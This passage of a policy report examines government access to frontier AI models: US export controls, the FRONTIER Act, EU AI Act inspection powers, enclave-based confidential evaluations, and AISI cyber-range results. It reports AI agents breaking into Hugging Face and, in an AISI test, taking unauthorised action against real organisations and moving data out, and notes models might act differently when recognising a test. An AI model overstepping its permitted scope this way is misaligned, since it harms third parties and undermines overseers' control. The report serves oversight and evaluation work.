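On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which removed them from public access. Two weeks later OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners. OpenAI said the government had requested this, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light" for the full launch.

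The Center for American Progress article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites these events to argue that companies now need the government's approval in practice. The think tank is a longstanding critic of President Trump, and the article's author, Adam Conner, also wrote the list of open questions for Lawfare. Conner accepts that no single step amounts to licensing and that another administration might also have acted against Mythos. He objects to the secrecy and to the lack of any court or legislature that could check a decision. The right-leaning James Madison Institute thinks the government can achieve its aims through voluntary testing, and worries that officials with coercive powers would use them to extract political concessions from AI companies.

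The events of June and July show that the government can delay a release, but not that it can inspect a model. Export controls let officials keep a product from foreign users, and a company might offer its model for testing to avoid them, but the government would have gained that access through pressure. The published order doesn't specify how much of the model a company has to open, or give an evaluator a way to challenge a partial answer.

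On 29 September the administration added a promise of private auditing when six AI companies signed a White House accord, summarised in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Under the accord, each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check whether its safety controls work, and an independent committee of its board should receive the auditor's reports. The two-page accord creates no new legal duty, so a company that dismissed a critical auditor would face embarrassment but no fine. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

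### The FRONTIER Act

A bill in Congress would turn some of these promises into legal requirements. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists the bill's main requirements as published descriptions of models, plans for managing risk, independent audits and reports of serious incidents. The number of requirements that apply to a developer would depend on its size.

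Outside auditors called "independent verification organisations", rather than government laboratories, would do much of the checking. Under the June draft that preceded the bill, CAISI would have licensed these auditors, and developers would have faced a $1 million penalty for each violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Companies objected to the draft's audits and data-sharing rules.

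The bill would add a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and a power to issue emergency orders, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). If a model posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", the government could issue such an order, and the model would have to go to one of the verification organisations. The verifier would then judge whether the developer had reduced the risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh it. This is hard for an auditor to judge, because tests can show whether a model helps with a cyberattack but not how much good it will do in hospitals or factories, and the developer has a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits.

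The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of September. One of the sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pressing for a committee session that month to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), no AI bill that passed committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

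### What the EU can demand

The European Commission has had the power to inspect general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026, when it became able to enforce the AI Act's rules on them. *Article 92* of the act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model to check whether the company is complying with the act, if the documents already demanded under Article 91 are not enough. The office can also evaluate the most capable models to investigate Europe-wide risks, particularly after an alert from the act's scientific panel of independent experts. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The company must then provide access, and the Commission must tell it the reason, the deadline and the fine for refusing.

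Article 92 mentions access through a programming interface (the connection through which software sends requests to a model) and to source code. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, lets the Commission ask for the weights, the machines and software that run the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state during a conversation. It can ask for everything that the company's own employees can reach. Researchers on NDIF can inspect and change open models in similar ways, but outsiders normally cannot do this with closed ones. The access has to suit the purpose of the evaluation, so the Commission could not justify taking the weights to answer a question that ordinary queries would settle.

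The Commission can also set a minimum speed, and the regulation covers both the delay before each answer and the total volume that the connection can carry. Without a minimum, a company could technically comply by offering a connection too slow to use. At 100 tokens a second, one attempt at AISI's simulated attack could take more than 11 days if the model used its full allowance of 100 million tokens. An evaluator who wanted ten such attempts within the code of practice's 20 business days would have to run them in parallel.

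A developer that records an evaluator's questions can work out what the evaluator suspects, and could train the model to do well on the same questions next time. The Commission may therefore order the company to switch off any logging of its access, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. Compliance is hard to check if the tests run on the company's servers, because the evaluators see only what comes back to them. Employee-level access would let them inspect the logging settings, but they would still have to trust that nobody was copying their questions elsewhere.

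### Who may test for the Commission

The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. Before appointing them, it must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company, and whether they have had a contract with the company under evaluation or any other provider over at least the previous 12 months. The experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment.

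A recent contract with a developer does not automatically exclude an expert, which is probably wise. Until now, most people who wanted to gain experience testing frontier models before release have needed an agreement with a developer, so a strict ban would rule out many of the most experienced testers. But the Commission will sometimes have to decide whether a tester who worked for OpenAI in the spring can be impartial about OpenAI, or about Anthropic, in the autumn.

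A company can object to an expert but cannot veto one. The Commission may end an appointment because of an objection only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert does not meet the criteria. Under a lower standard, a company could have a critic removed just by raising a doubt.

### What happens if a company refuses

Companies can be fined up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The percentage therefore sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

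Fining a company takes time. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can ask to see the evidence and can later challenge a fine in court, as X did with its fine under the Digital Services Act. By the time the case ended, the model concerned might be several versions out of date.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, provided there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the act. It can, for example, keep the model off the market. A company that expects most of its sales in the first few months after a launch may fear this more than a fine several years later.

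The AI Act's powers cover only models that companies supply in the EU, so a company could avoid inspection by not supplying a model there. That would be expensive for a popular general-purpose product, but much less so for a model like Mythos 5.1, which only selected partners may use. The UK would face the same limit with similar powers.

### Whether the Commission has used its power

The Commission does not appear to have ordered access to a model under Article 92 yet. The AI Office sent companies its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Such requests naturally come first, because an evaluation to check compliance is lawful only if the information already gathered is insufficient.

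The Commission has also made threats. When a journalist asked on 11 September about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with specific incidents. That week ENISA was starting to test Mythos 5, which it had obtained through months of negotiation, but it had no access to the newer model. ENISA is a separate agency with no powers under Article 92, but the episode shows that European bodies were still relying on a company's consent after the law had taken effect.

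The AI Office has not yet decided how the deepest form of access would work. On 27 November it invited experts to an online workshop in January 2027 on "embedded evaluation", in which outsiders work inside a company for an extended period with much the same access as its staff. In its *Call for participants*, the European Commission asks which qualifications such evaluators need, whether they should see training data and models that the company uses only internally, how long they should stay, and on what grounds a company could delay or black out parts of their report. Hungary has already proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies.

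Access to a model may not settle what counts as safe. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that companies still decide what "safe" means, which results count as conclusive and when to stop testing, and that nobody makes them disclose these decisions. Suppose a company stops after 50 harmless runs and calls the model safe. An evaluator with the weights could do 500 more, but would have to ask the company why it stopped at 50. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which companies would have to fill in but could answer however they chose.

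### Who supplies the computers

Neither Article 92 nor the regulation contains a clause on who provides or pays for the computing power. In practice this depends on the kind of access. If evaluators use an interface, the model runs on the company's machines, and the company would need to set aside enough of them to meet the speed requirements. It isn't clear whether the company could charge the Commission for this. The Commission could easily afford the roughly $30,000 that 3,000 runs of a long hacking task would cost.

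If the Commission took the weights, it would need its own computer to run the model. Europe's public supercomputers are probably big enough to run most closed models for testing, since even a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro needs only about 75 large GPUs. But they may not be secure enough, and a company would strongly resist having its most valuable asset copied onto a machine that hundreds of research groups share. A secure enclave could address this by running the model without letting the machine's operators or users see the weights.

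Running the model on a public computer would add to the evaluators' legal power of access, because the company could not log the tests, slow them down or secretly replace the model halfway through. The evaluators would still need the company's serving software and some help from its engineers to reproduce the commercial service.

### Academics have no right to apply

University researchers cannot use any of these routes to pursue their own questions. Under Article 92, the AI Office decides when to evaluate a model, and the Commission chooses the experts through an open call, a standing list, the scientific panel or a public tender. An academic can answer the call or bid for the contract. If appointed, they would work on the Commission's question and have to keep the company's secrets, which could stop them from publishing much of what they saw.

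Under Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act, officially vetted researchers can request data from the largest online platforms for their own studies of risks to society. The AI Act has no equivalent provision for AI models.

In the United States, the June 2026 order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and the UK's AISI cannot share access that a company has given only to it. A researcher in either country can ask the company directly for access or seek a job with the evaluators.

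Suppose the university group that wants to test an image tool like Grok's has won a large grant of time on a public supercomputer. It can test the tool as an ordinary customer, if the terms of use allow that, and send its results to the Commission. If the tool runs on a general-purpose model, the AI Office might open an evaluation and inspect the model. The scientific panel could also raise an alert if the danger were serious enough. The group itself would gain no further access unless the Commission appointed one of its members, and it would still have no copy of the model to run on the supercomputer.

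## Testing confidential models without exposing them

A company that opens a private model to outside testers, voluntarily or on the European Commission's orders, could lose control of the weights. It also has to protect trade secrets in its software and its users' personal data. Testers need to keep their questions secret, because a test loses its value once its questions get into a model's training data. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that found strong evidence of such leaks for about half of the 31 models it examined. Questions about biological weapons may also be dangerous for anyone else to see.

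The testers also need to know that the company has given them the model it sells. How well each side can protect itself depends largely on where the test runs.

### Four places to run a test

| Place | Who sees the weights | Who sees the questions | Who can interfere | What a breach could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's public service | The developer | The developer and the testers | The developer, by changing the model or its filters | The questions |
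| The developer's offices | The developer, and the testers if it lets them | Usually both sides | The developer, which controls the machines | The questions, and any trade secrets the testers learn |
| A secure enclave on a neutral machine | The developer | The testers | The machine's owner, who can switch it off | The questions and the weights |
| A public facility with a copy of the weights | The developer and the facility's staff | The testers, and perhaps the facility's staff | The facility or its government | The weights, which nobody can recall |

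Testing a model through the company's public service is the cheapest of these options, and it does not require moving the weights. Companies can promise not to record the test questions. Trask, Messing and colleagues say that such promises have long kept test questions confidential, but testers cannot check whether a company has kept its promise.

Auditors can work at the developer's offices when they need to see material that the company would never send out. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing some of it to only part of the audit team, on site and under a strict nondisclosure agreement. Outside investigators have already worked inside OpenAI. But the developer decides which rooms and machines visitors can use, and the nondisclosure agreement may limit what they can publish.

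Testers have the most freedom at a public facility with its own copy of the weights, but companies are reluctant to hand over a copy. Trask, Messing and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted frontier weights so that it could keep its test questions secret.

A secure enclave can hide the testers' questions as well as the company's weights, even from the owner of the machine.

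### How an enclave test works

The protection starts in the chip. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each processor, which uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone check that a signature came from a genuine chip. Each time an enclave starts, the chip makes a separate, temporary key to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and it destroys that key when the enclave stops.

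Suppose a government institute wants to put 1,000 secret questions to a company's model. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a procedure that would work roughly as follows:

1. The company supplies a fake model and the institute supplies fake questions, in the same formats as the real ones. The institute uses them to write and try out its test program.
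2. Both sides read the program and agree on what it may do, what results it will release and who will receive them.
3. The chip proves which software the enclave is running. This is called attestation. The chip signs a list of fingerprints, one for each layer of software, and each side compares them with the fingerprints of the software it approved.
4. If everything matches, the company sends in the weights and the institute sends in the questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave.
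5. The enclave runs the program, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

Each side can include a fresh random number in its attestation request, and the chip must repeat that number in its signed reply. This stops a dishonest host from passing off an old reply as a new one.

Attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. A program with a flaw could send the questions to the company and still pass attestation, as long as both sides had approved it. Someone therefore has to read the code. It also helps if the developers publish source code that always compiles to exactly the same file, because anyone can then compile it and check that the file's fingerprint matches the one the chip reports.

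This is awkward for AI companies, whose code for running a model is often secret too. OpenMined, the nonprofit behind most of the trials so far, has a partial solution in which the AI company blacks out the sensitive lines and a tool checks that the hidden code uses only operations from an agreed list. These are basic steps, such as adding two tables of numbers, that cannot send anything out of the enclave. The company must also ensure that the institute's program cannot copy pieces of the weights into the results.

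Even then, both sides have to trust that the machine's owner and the chip's manufacturer won't work together to read the enclave's contents. Reading them should be impossible otherwise.

### OpenMined's pilots

Enclaves are one of several privacy-enhancing technologies, which let people learn from data they cannot see in full. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so they reveal very little about any one person. OpenMined combines these methods in a free software library called PySyft.

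The simplest pilot described in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) was a 2023 project with the Christchurch Call, a coalition against extremist content formed after the 2019 terrorist attacks in New Zealand. The project did not need an enclave. The French video site Dailymotion used a secure server to hold data showing how strongly its algorithm recommended each video. Outside researchers wrote their code using mock data, and Dailymotion reviewed it before letting it run on the real records. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos.

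The researchers never saw the records, so the two sides could skip much of the usual legal review. But Dailymotion had chosen the data and could have turned down the question. If it had removed awkward records beforehand, the researchers could not have known.

In 2024 OpenMined tried an enclave with Anthropic and the UK's AISI. GPT-2, a small model OpenAI published in 2019, stood in for Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public set of biology questions stood in for AISI's test data. With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and the participants spent the other 96% of the time on preparation and approvals. OpenMined later acknowledged, in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, that the pilot had missed its central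 goal because neither side had risked a real secret.

Both sides did so in the next pilots, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, by Isaac, Messing and Lum. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller commercial models. AVERI, the auditing nonprofit where Miles Brundage works, tested it on questions about weapons, cyberattacks, hate speech and self-harm. The questions came from a reserve, held by the benchmarking group MLCommons, that no model had ever processed. Only AVERI could decrypt the answers, and its staff graded them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test on content that would be harmful in Singapore.

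The technical report gives no scores, so the pilots show that such a test is possible but not how safe the model is. Staff from all the participating organisations wrote the report, and they acknowledge weaknesses in the test. Some of Google's code was too hard to rewrite in a form that outsiders could inspect, and AVERI agreed to go ahead anyway. The test ran in Google's own cloud, and Google's services signed and verified the attestation.

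Google therefore developed the model, owned the machine and checked the proof. AVERI had to trust the chips from Intel and Nvidia, as well as Google, the company it was hiding its questions from. A university or government computing centre with suitable chips would be a better host, since it would have no commercial interest in either side's secrets. Public ownership could provide such a host, which a legal right to inspect does not.

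The US standards institute, NIST, has also started working with OpenMined on tests that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

Beers and Toner concluded from the first two pilots that companies could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. Those pilots involved only GPT-2 and five rows of biology questions, which is weak evidence for such a broad claim. The Gemini pilots make the claim more convincing for small models. However, the companies in OpenMined's early pilots could refuse any question they disliked, and Beers and Toner wanted legislation to make companies cooperate with important research.

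### Whether the tested model is the one on sale

An enclave can also help show that customers are getting the model the auditors tested. A program called a hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight produces a completely different fingerprint. At 256 bits, the chance that two different files share a fingerprint is about 1 in 10⁷⁷, and in practice nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint to the weights.

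During the test, the enclave calculates the fingerprint of the weights and includes it in its signed report. The company then has to run its commercial service in enclaves too, so that each server can produce its own report. A customer's software can compare the two fingerprints and refuse to connect if they differ. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes such a scheme, with audit results in a public registry that users can check.

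If the commercial service runs on ordinary servers, customers must trust the company's claim that it uses the same weights as the tested model. The Gemini pilots did not solve this problem. AVERI could have compared the enclave's answers with those from Google's public service, but similar answers are much weaker evidence than matching fingerprints. AVERI also could not have used its secret questions in that comparison without showing them to Google.

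Fingerprints can also differ for innocent reasons. Companies often compress a model to make it cheaper to run, and the compressed file has a new fingerprint even if the model's answers hardly change. The auditors would have to test the compressed version as well, or have an enclave confirm that it came from the weights they tested.

A matching fingerprint confirms the model's weights but not the rest of the product. A company could switch off the filter that stops an image tool from undressing people, and the fingerprint would stay the same. It would also stay the same if the company changed a chatbot's hidden instructions, the software that runs the model or the tools that an agent can use.

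Attestation can cover the software that runs a model and the model's hidden instructions, as well as the model itself. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a public list of approved versions of all three. Each time the company changed one of them, it would have to add an entry to the list, and the auditors would have to decide whether to test again. Tools are harder to attest, because an agent that searches the web may find different pages each time even if its fingerprint stays the same. Auditors also can't tell from a fingerprint whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

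### Speed and size

Encryption slows a model down, and how much depends heavily on the software. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) found a slowdown of 4% to 8% on Nvidia's H100, the GPU used in the Gemini pilots. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) measured larger drops in output, of 15% (from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens a second) for a model with 7 billion parameters and 17% for one with 30 billion. At those rates, a test that normally takes 1,000 GPU-hours would take about 1,180 on the smaller model and 1,210 on the larger one.

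Auditors can reduce the loss by sending questions in large batches. *EnclaveX* (2026) found that the loss on the newer H200 shrank as batches and inputs grew.

The best results come from Asad and Grunseid's *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). They ran a model with 229 billion parameters on Nvidia's B200 and lost about 1.5% of its speed on four GPUs and 3% on eight. With standard software or unsuitable settings, the loss could reach 30% to 40%. Much of that loss came from the many small commands the main processor sends to the GPU. Encryption raised the time for each command from about 3.5 microseconds to 16, but software that bundles the commands avoids most of the delay. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which develops software for this kind of hardware, though they say Nvidia has reported similar figures.

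Speed is therefore a minor problem for tests that fit on one machine. Training slows down more, by 10% to 13% on eight GPUs, which would matter to auditors who wanted to fine-tune a model inside an enclave.

The largest models are harder to test confidentially. Asad and Grunseid's eight GPUs have about 1.5 terabytes of usable memory in total, while the uncompressed weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro would fill 6 terabytes. A closed model of that size would need at least five such machines, and Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead of encrypting traffic between machines. The 2024 pilot team also warned that the timing of messages between many GPUs could reveal details of a model's design. Trask, Messing and colleagues used a single GPU for Gemini and name large clusters as their next step.

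### Weaknesses in the hardware

Researchers keep finding ways into enclaves. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to the chip maker AMD's enclave technology, mentions two attacks, BadRAM and Battering RAM. Both make the processor access the wrong locations in memory, and Battering RAM uses a cheap device placed between the processor and its memory.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports an attack that used software alone to extract the secret seed behind the attestation key of an older AMD server chip, EPYC Milan. Someone with that seed could, in principle, sign a false report that a machine was running approved software. The company would find the signature genuine and send its weights to the attacker.

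Intel's technology, which protected the main processor in the Gemini pilots, has had flaws too. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of Nvidia's confidential GPUs, cites several in both Intel's and AMD's designs. It also notes that Nvidia does not claim to stop sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening a chip to probe its connections. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for attesting facts about large models, also does not cover physical attacks or the swapping of one GPU for another.

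Manufacturers can fix some flaws with updates, but security still depends on who has access to the building. If the developer owns the machine, its staff have the best opportunity to attach a device and read the test questions, and if the testers own it, they have the best opportunity to steal the weights. A neutral public host removes both conflicts of interest, provided it can guard the machine properly.

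### Security at public facilities

Guarding frontier weights is much harder than running a shared research computer, and the UK is still working out what it would require. In January 2026 its science department, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) launched a call for information, *Secure AI infrastructure* (UK government, 2026). They asked how to prevent the theft of weights and how to verify that a system is running exactly the approved weights. They also asked which methods were ready for use, what they would cost and what evidence would show that they worked. Evidently the government did not yet have a settled standard for certifying facilities. It planned to use the answers to design small technical trials.

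A public laboratory also has to protect itself from the models it tests. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a hacking test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute had run one challenge 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but an agent that can send data out of a laboratory might also be able to send out any model weights stored there.

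AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests for about two months. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it reported that it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring tests as they ran and reconsidered their design. It resumed most of the work around the start of October, after help from the NCSC.

The agents had internet access because real attackers have it, and a hacking test without it may underestimate what a model can do. But a machine that holds a company's weights should have as little contact with the internet as possible. To run realistic tests and protect the weights, a facility would have to keep the weights on one system, let the agent act through another and strictly control what passed between them. The UK programme lists that kind of separation as a possible research topic, including whether it can work without slowing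 the model too much.

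## Protecting critical infrastructure

Critical infrastructure means the services a society cannot safely go without, such as electricity, water, hospitals and banking, and the systems that run them. US law applies the term to systems so vital that losing them would debilitate security, the economy or public health. The operators range from large companies to small towns with hardly any IT staff.

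Public AI infrastructure could help protect critical infrastructure in three ways. A public laboratory can measure how well AI models carry out cyberattacks. Public tools and computers can help operators find and repair flaws in their software before attackers exploit them. A government could also keep a model in reserve, with the machines to run it, so that essential services can continue if a private supplier fails or withdraws. AISI already does much of the measuring, while private companies have taken the lead in finding flaws. The sudden withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026 is the best available test of the case for a reserve.

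### AISI's cyber ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network on which people or AI agents can attempt attacks without harming anyone. AISI uses ranges because a single hacking puzzle tests only one skill, while a real attack can take dozens of linked steps across many machines. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Another range, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and turbines.

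The first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested could not complete the Cooling Tower cyber range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It got stuck in the parts of the range that resemble an ordinary office network, so the failure revealed little about its skill with industrial equipment. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reports that AISI then received a newer version of the model, which became the first to complete the range.

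| Range | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

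Luck may explain some of the improvement on The Last Ones. The two versions of Mythos Preview together succeeded in nine of 20 attempts. If those successes had been distributed randomly among the attempts, the newer version would have had at least six of them about 18% of the time. The Cooling Tower result is firmer, because a single success proves that the model can complete it.

AISI's ranges from the spring were easy targets in some respects. They had no active defenders and few defensive tools, and a model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

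AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates a commercial research company, not an energy supplier as its name suggests. Its defences follow many good practices, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. Two OpenAI models broke in the first time AISI tested them. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, a true success rate of at least 78% on this range.

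*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's typical successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, so the public could not expect the same help from it. The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security staff or AI system responded to the attack. A network configuration mistake also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. On the other hand, the range had none of the forgotten old equipment found in most real organisations, and Zorz notes that a larger budget or a human guiding the agent might have improved the results.

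The absence of defenders matters most when judging the risk to a particular operator. A security team on duty around the clock would have had most of a day to notice the intrusion, but a small water company whose only computer specialist works office hours might not notice it until the next morning.

AISI also tracks the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would multiply it by 2.8 in a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, which would multiply the length by 5.9 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both exceeded the faster trend. An operator that replaces its control systems every 15 years cannot plan around a forecast that changes this much in three months, but it can learn from it that old equipment will need better protection soon.

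Attacks outside the laboratory rose later than the test results. In September 2026, software makers were issuing security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably. By late November, the UK's NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers were using cheap open models and familiar weaknesses, so they did not need models as capable as those that beat Zero Energy. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years.

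AISI can give such warnings only about models it can test. Before releasing GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI gave AISI a version with the safeguards off, but AISI could not require Anthropic to do the same for Mythos 5.1.

### Tests on industrial equipment

Public laboratories have long studied whether an attacker could damage equipment such as turbines, a question researchers cannot answer with a simulated office network. In 2007 the US government's Idaho National Laboratory wrecked a large diesel generator using only computer commands, which convinced many engineers that a cyberattack could destroy machinery as well as steal data.

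The contractor Booz Allen has now run a similar test with AI agents in a laboratory cut off from other networks. Townsend reported in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (2026) that the agents met every objective in eight scenarios and moved physical equipment within minutes. A week later, Sabin (2026) covered research with similar findings in *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems*. Booz Allen sells security services to governments and infrastructure operators, so it benefits when they worry about such attacks. A public laboratory that repeated the test and published how closely its equipment matched a working plant would provide better evidence.

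The US Department of Energy has built two testbeds for AI models that the energy industry might use. Its Mjölnir AI Testbed lets utilities, grid operators and their suppliers attack a model under controlled conditions to see whether it behaves unsafely or reveals confidential data. It measures every model the same way so that utilities can compare them before buying. According to Wilkinson, of the news site FedScoop, companies can also use it while they work to comply with the administration's AI plans.

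The Department of Energy's other testbed, Stormbreaker, measures how well a model can perform defensive tasks or help an attacker. Users can change one part of the set-up, such as the model's instructions or tools, and keep everything else the same. They can also make a task steadily harder until the model fails. A grid operator could use this to find how many alarms a model can sort at once before it starts to miss real ones.

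These testbeds help operators choose an AI system, which they then have to connect to their own equipment. Power stations and waterworks differ in age, suppliers and layout, so no national laboratory could keep a copy of each one. A model that performed well on Stormbreaker might still misinterpret readings from a 30-year-old pump.

### Finding flaws with company models and public tools

Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and offered it to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* reports that the early partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws. There were roughly 50 of these partners, so they found about 200 flaws each on average. In June 2026 Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, bringing the total to about 200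 and extending the project to power, water and healthcare.

This head start lasts only until attackers can get a similar model elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) cites sceptics who point out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 did as well as the first version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

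The US government tried a more open approach in the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest that ended in August 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software without human help. DARPA, the military research agency that ran the contest, reported that the systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43. They also found 18 real flaws and supplied repairs for 11. The average cost was about $152 per task. DARPA arranged for all seven teams to publish their systems, and four were available on the day it announced the winners.

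Anyone can download these tools, and no company can withdraw them. They are more useful to software makers and volunteer programmers than to hospitals, because they work on source code, which the buyer of a scanner or a pump controller seldom has. They were also designed to use commercial language models. A public computing centre could adapt them to an open-weight model and run them for people who maintain important software but cannot afford the commercial fees, though the adapted tools might find fewer flaws.

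Public agencies can also act as go-betweens. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, can now use Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. If the companies permit it, ENISA could check software for thousands of small operators that would never get such access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* shows the weakness of this arrangement, since ENISA spent the summer negotiating while Glasswing's members were already at work.

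### Who gets help

Anthropic decides who joins Project Glasswing. New members must meet the company's security requirements, which makes sense for such a dangerous model but probably excludes the operators with the weakest defences. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that the company declined to name the new members, so outsiders cannot check whether it favoured its own customers or turned down a hospital with a good case.

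About 200 organisations is a small number compared with the roughly 50,000 community water systems, most of which serve small towns, and about 6,000 hospitals in the United States alone. But a water company can benefit from Mythos without having access to it. If Glasswing finds a flaw in an operating system and its maker issues a fix, everyone who installs the fix is safer. Anthropic's new members include companies and nonprofits whose code many others rely on, and giving them priority probably protects more people than giving the same places to individual utilities.

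This leaves out flaws in how each operator has set up its own network, and in specialised equipment that only a few operators use. A public programme could offer to check these. Testing each of the 50,000 water systems once, at the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra typically cost on Zero Energy, would take $8.4 million of computing, about a fifth of what New York paid for Empire AI's second machine. It would cost far more to pay people to supervise each test so that it did not interrupt the water supply, and then explain the results to a town that may have nobody able to act on them.

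A public programme would also have to choose whom to help first. It could publish its rules and rank operators by how many people would lose an essential service, how long those people could manage without it and how little the operator could afford to do alone. A small rural hospital would rank higher on this list than on one that ranked customers by how well protected they are. Ministers might still move operators in their own constituencies up the list, but applicants could see the rules and appeal.

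### Installing the repairs

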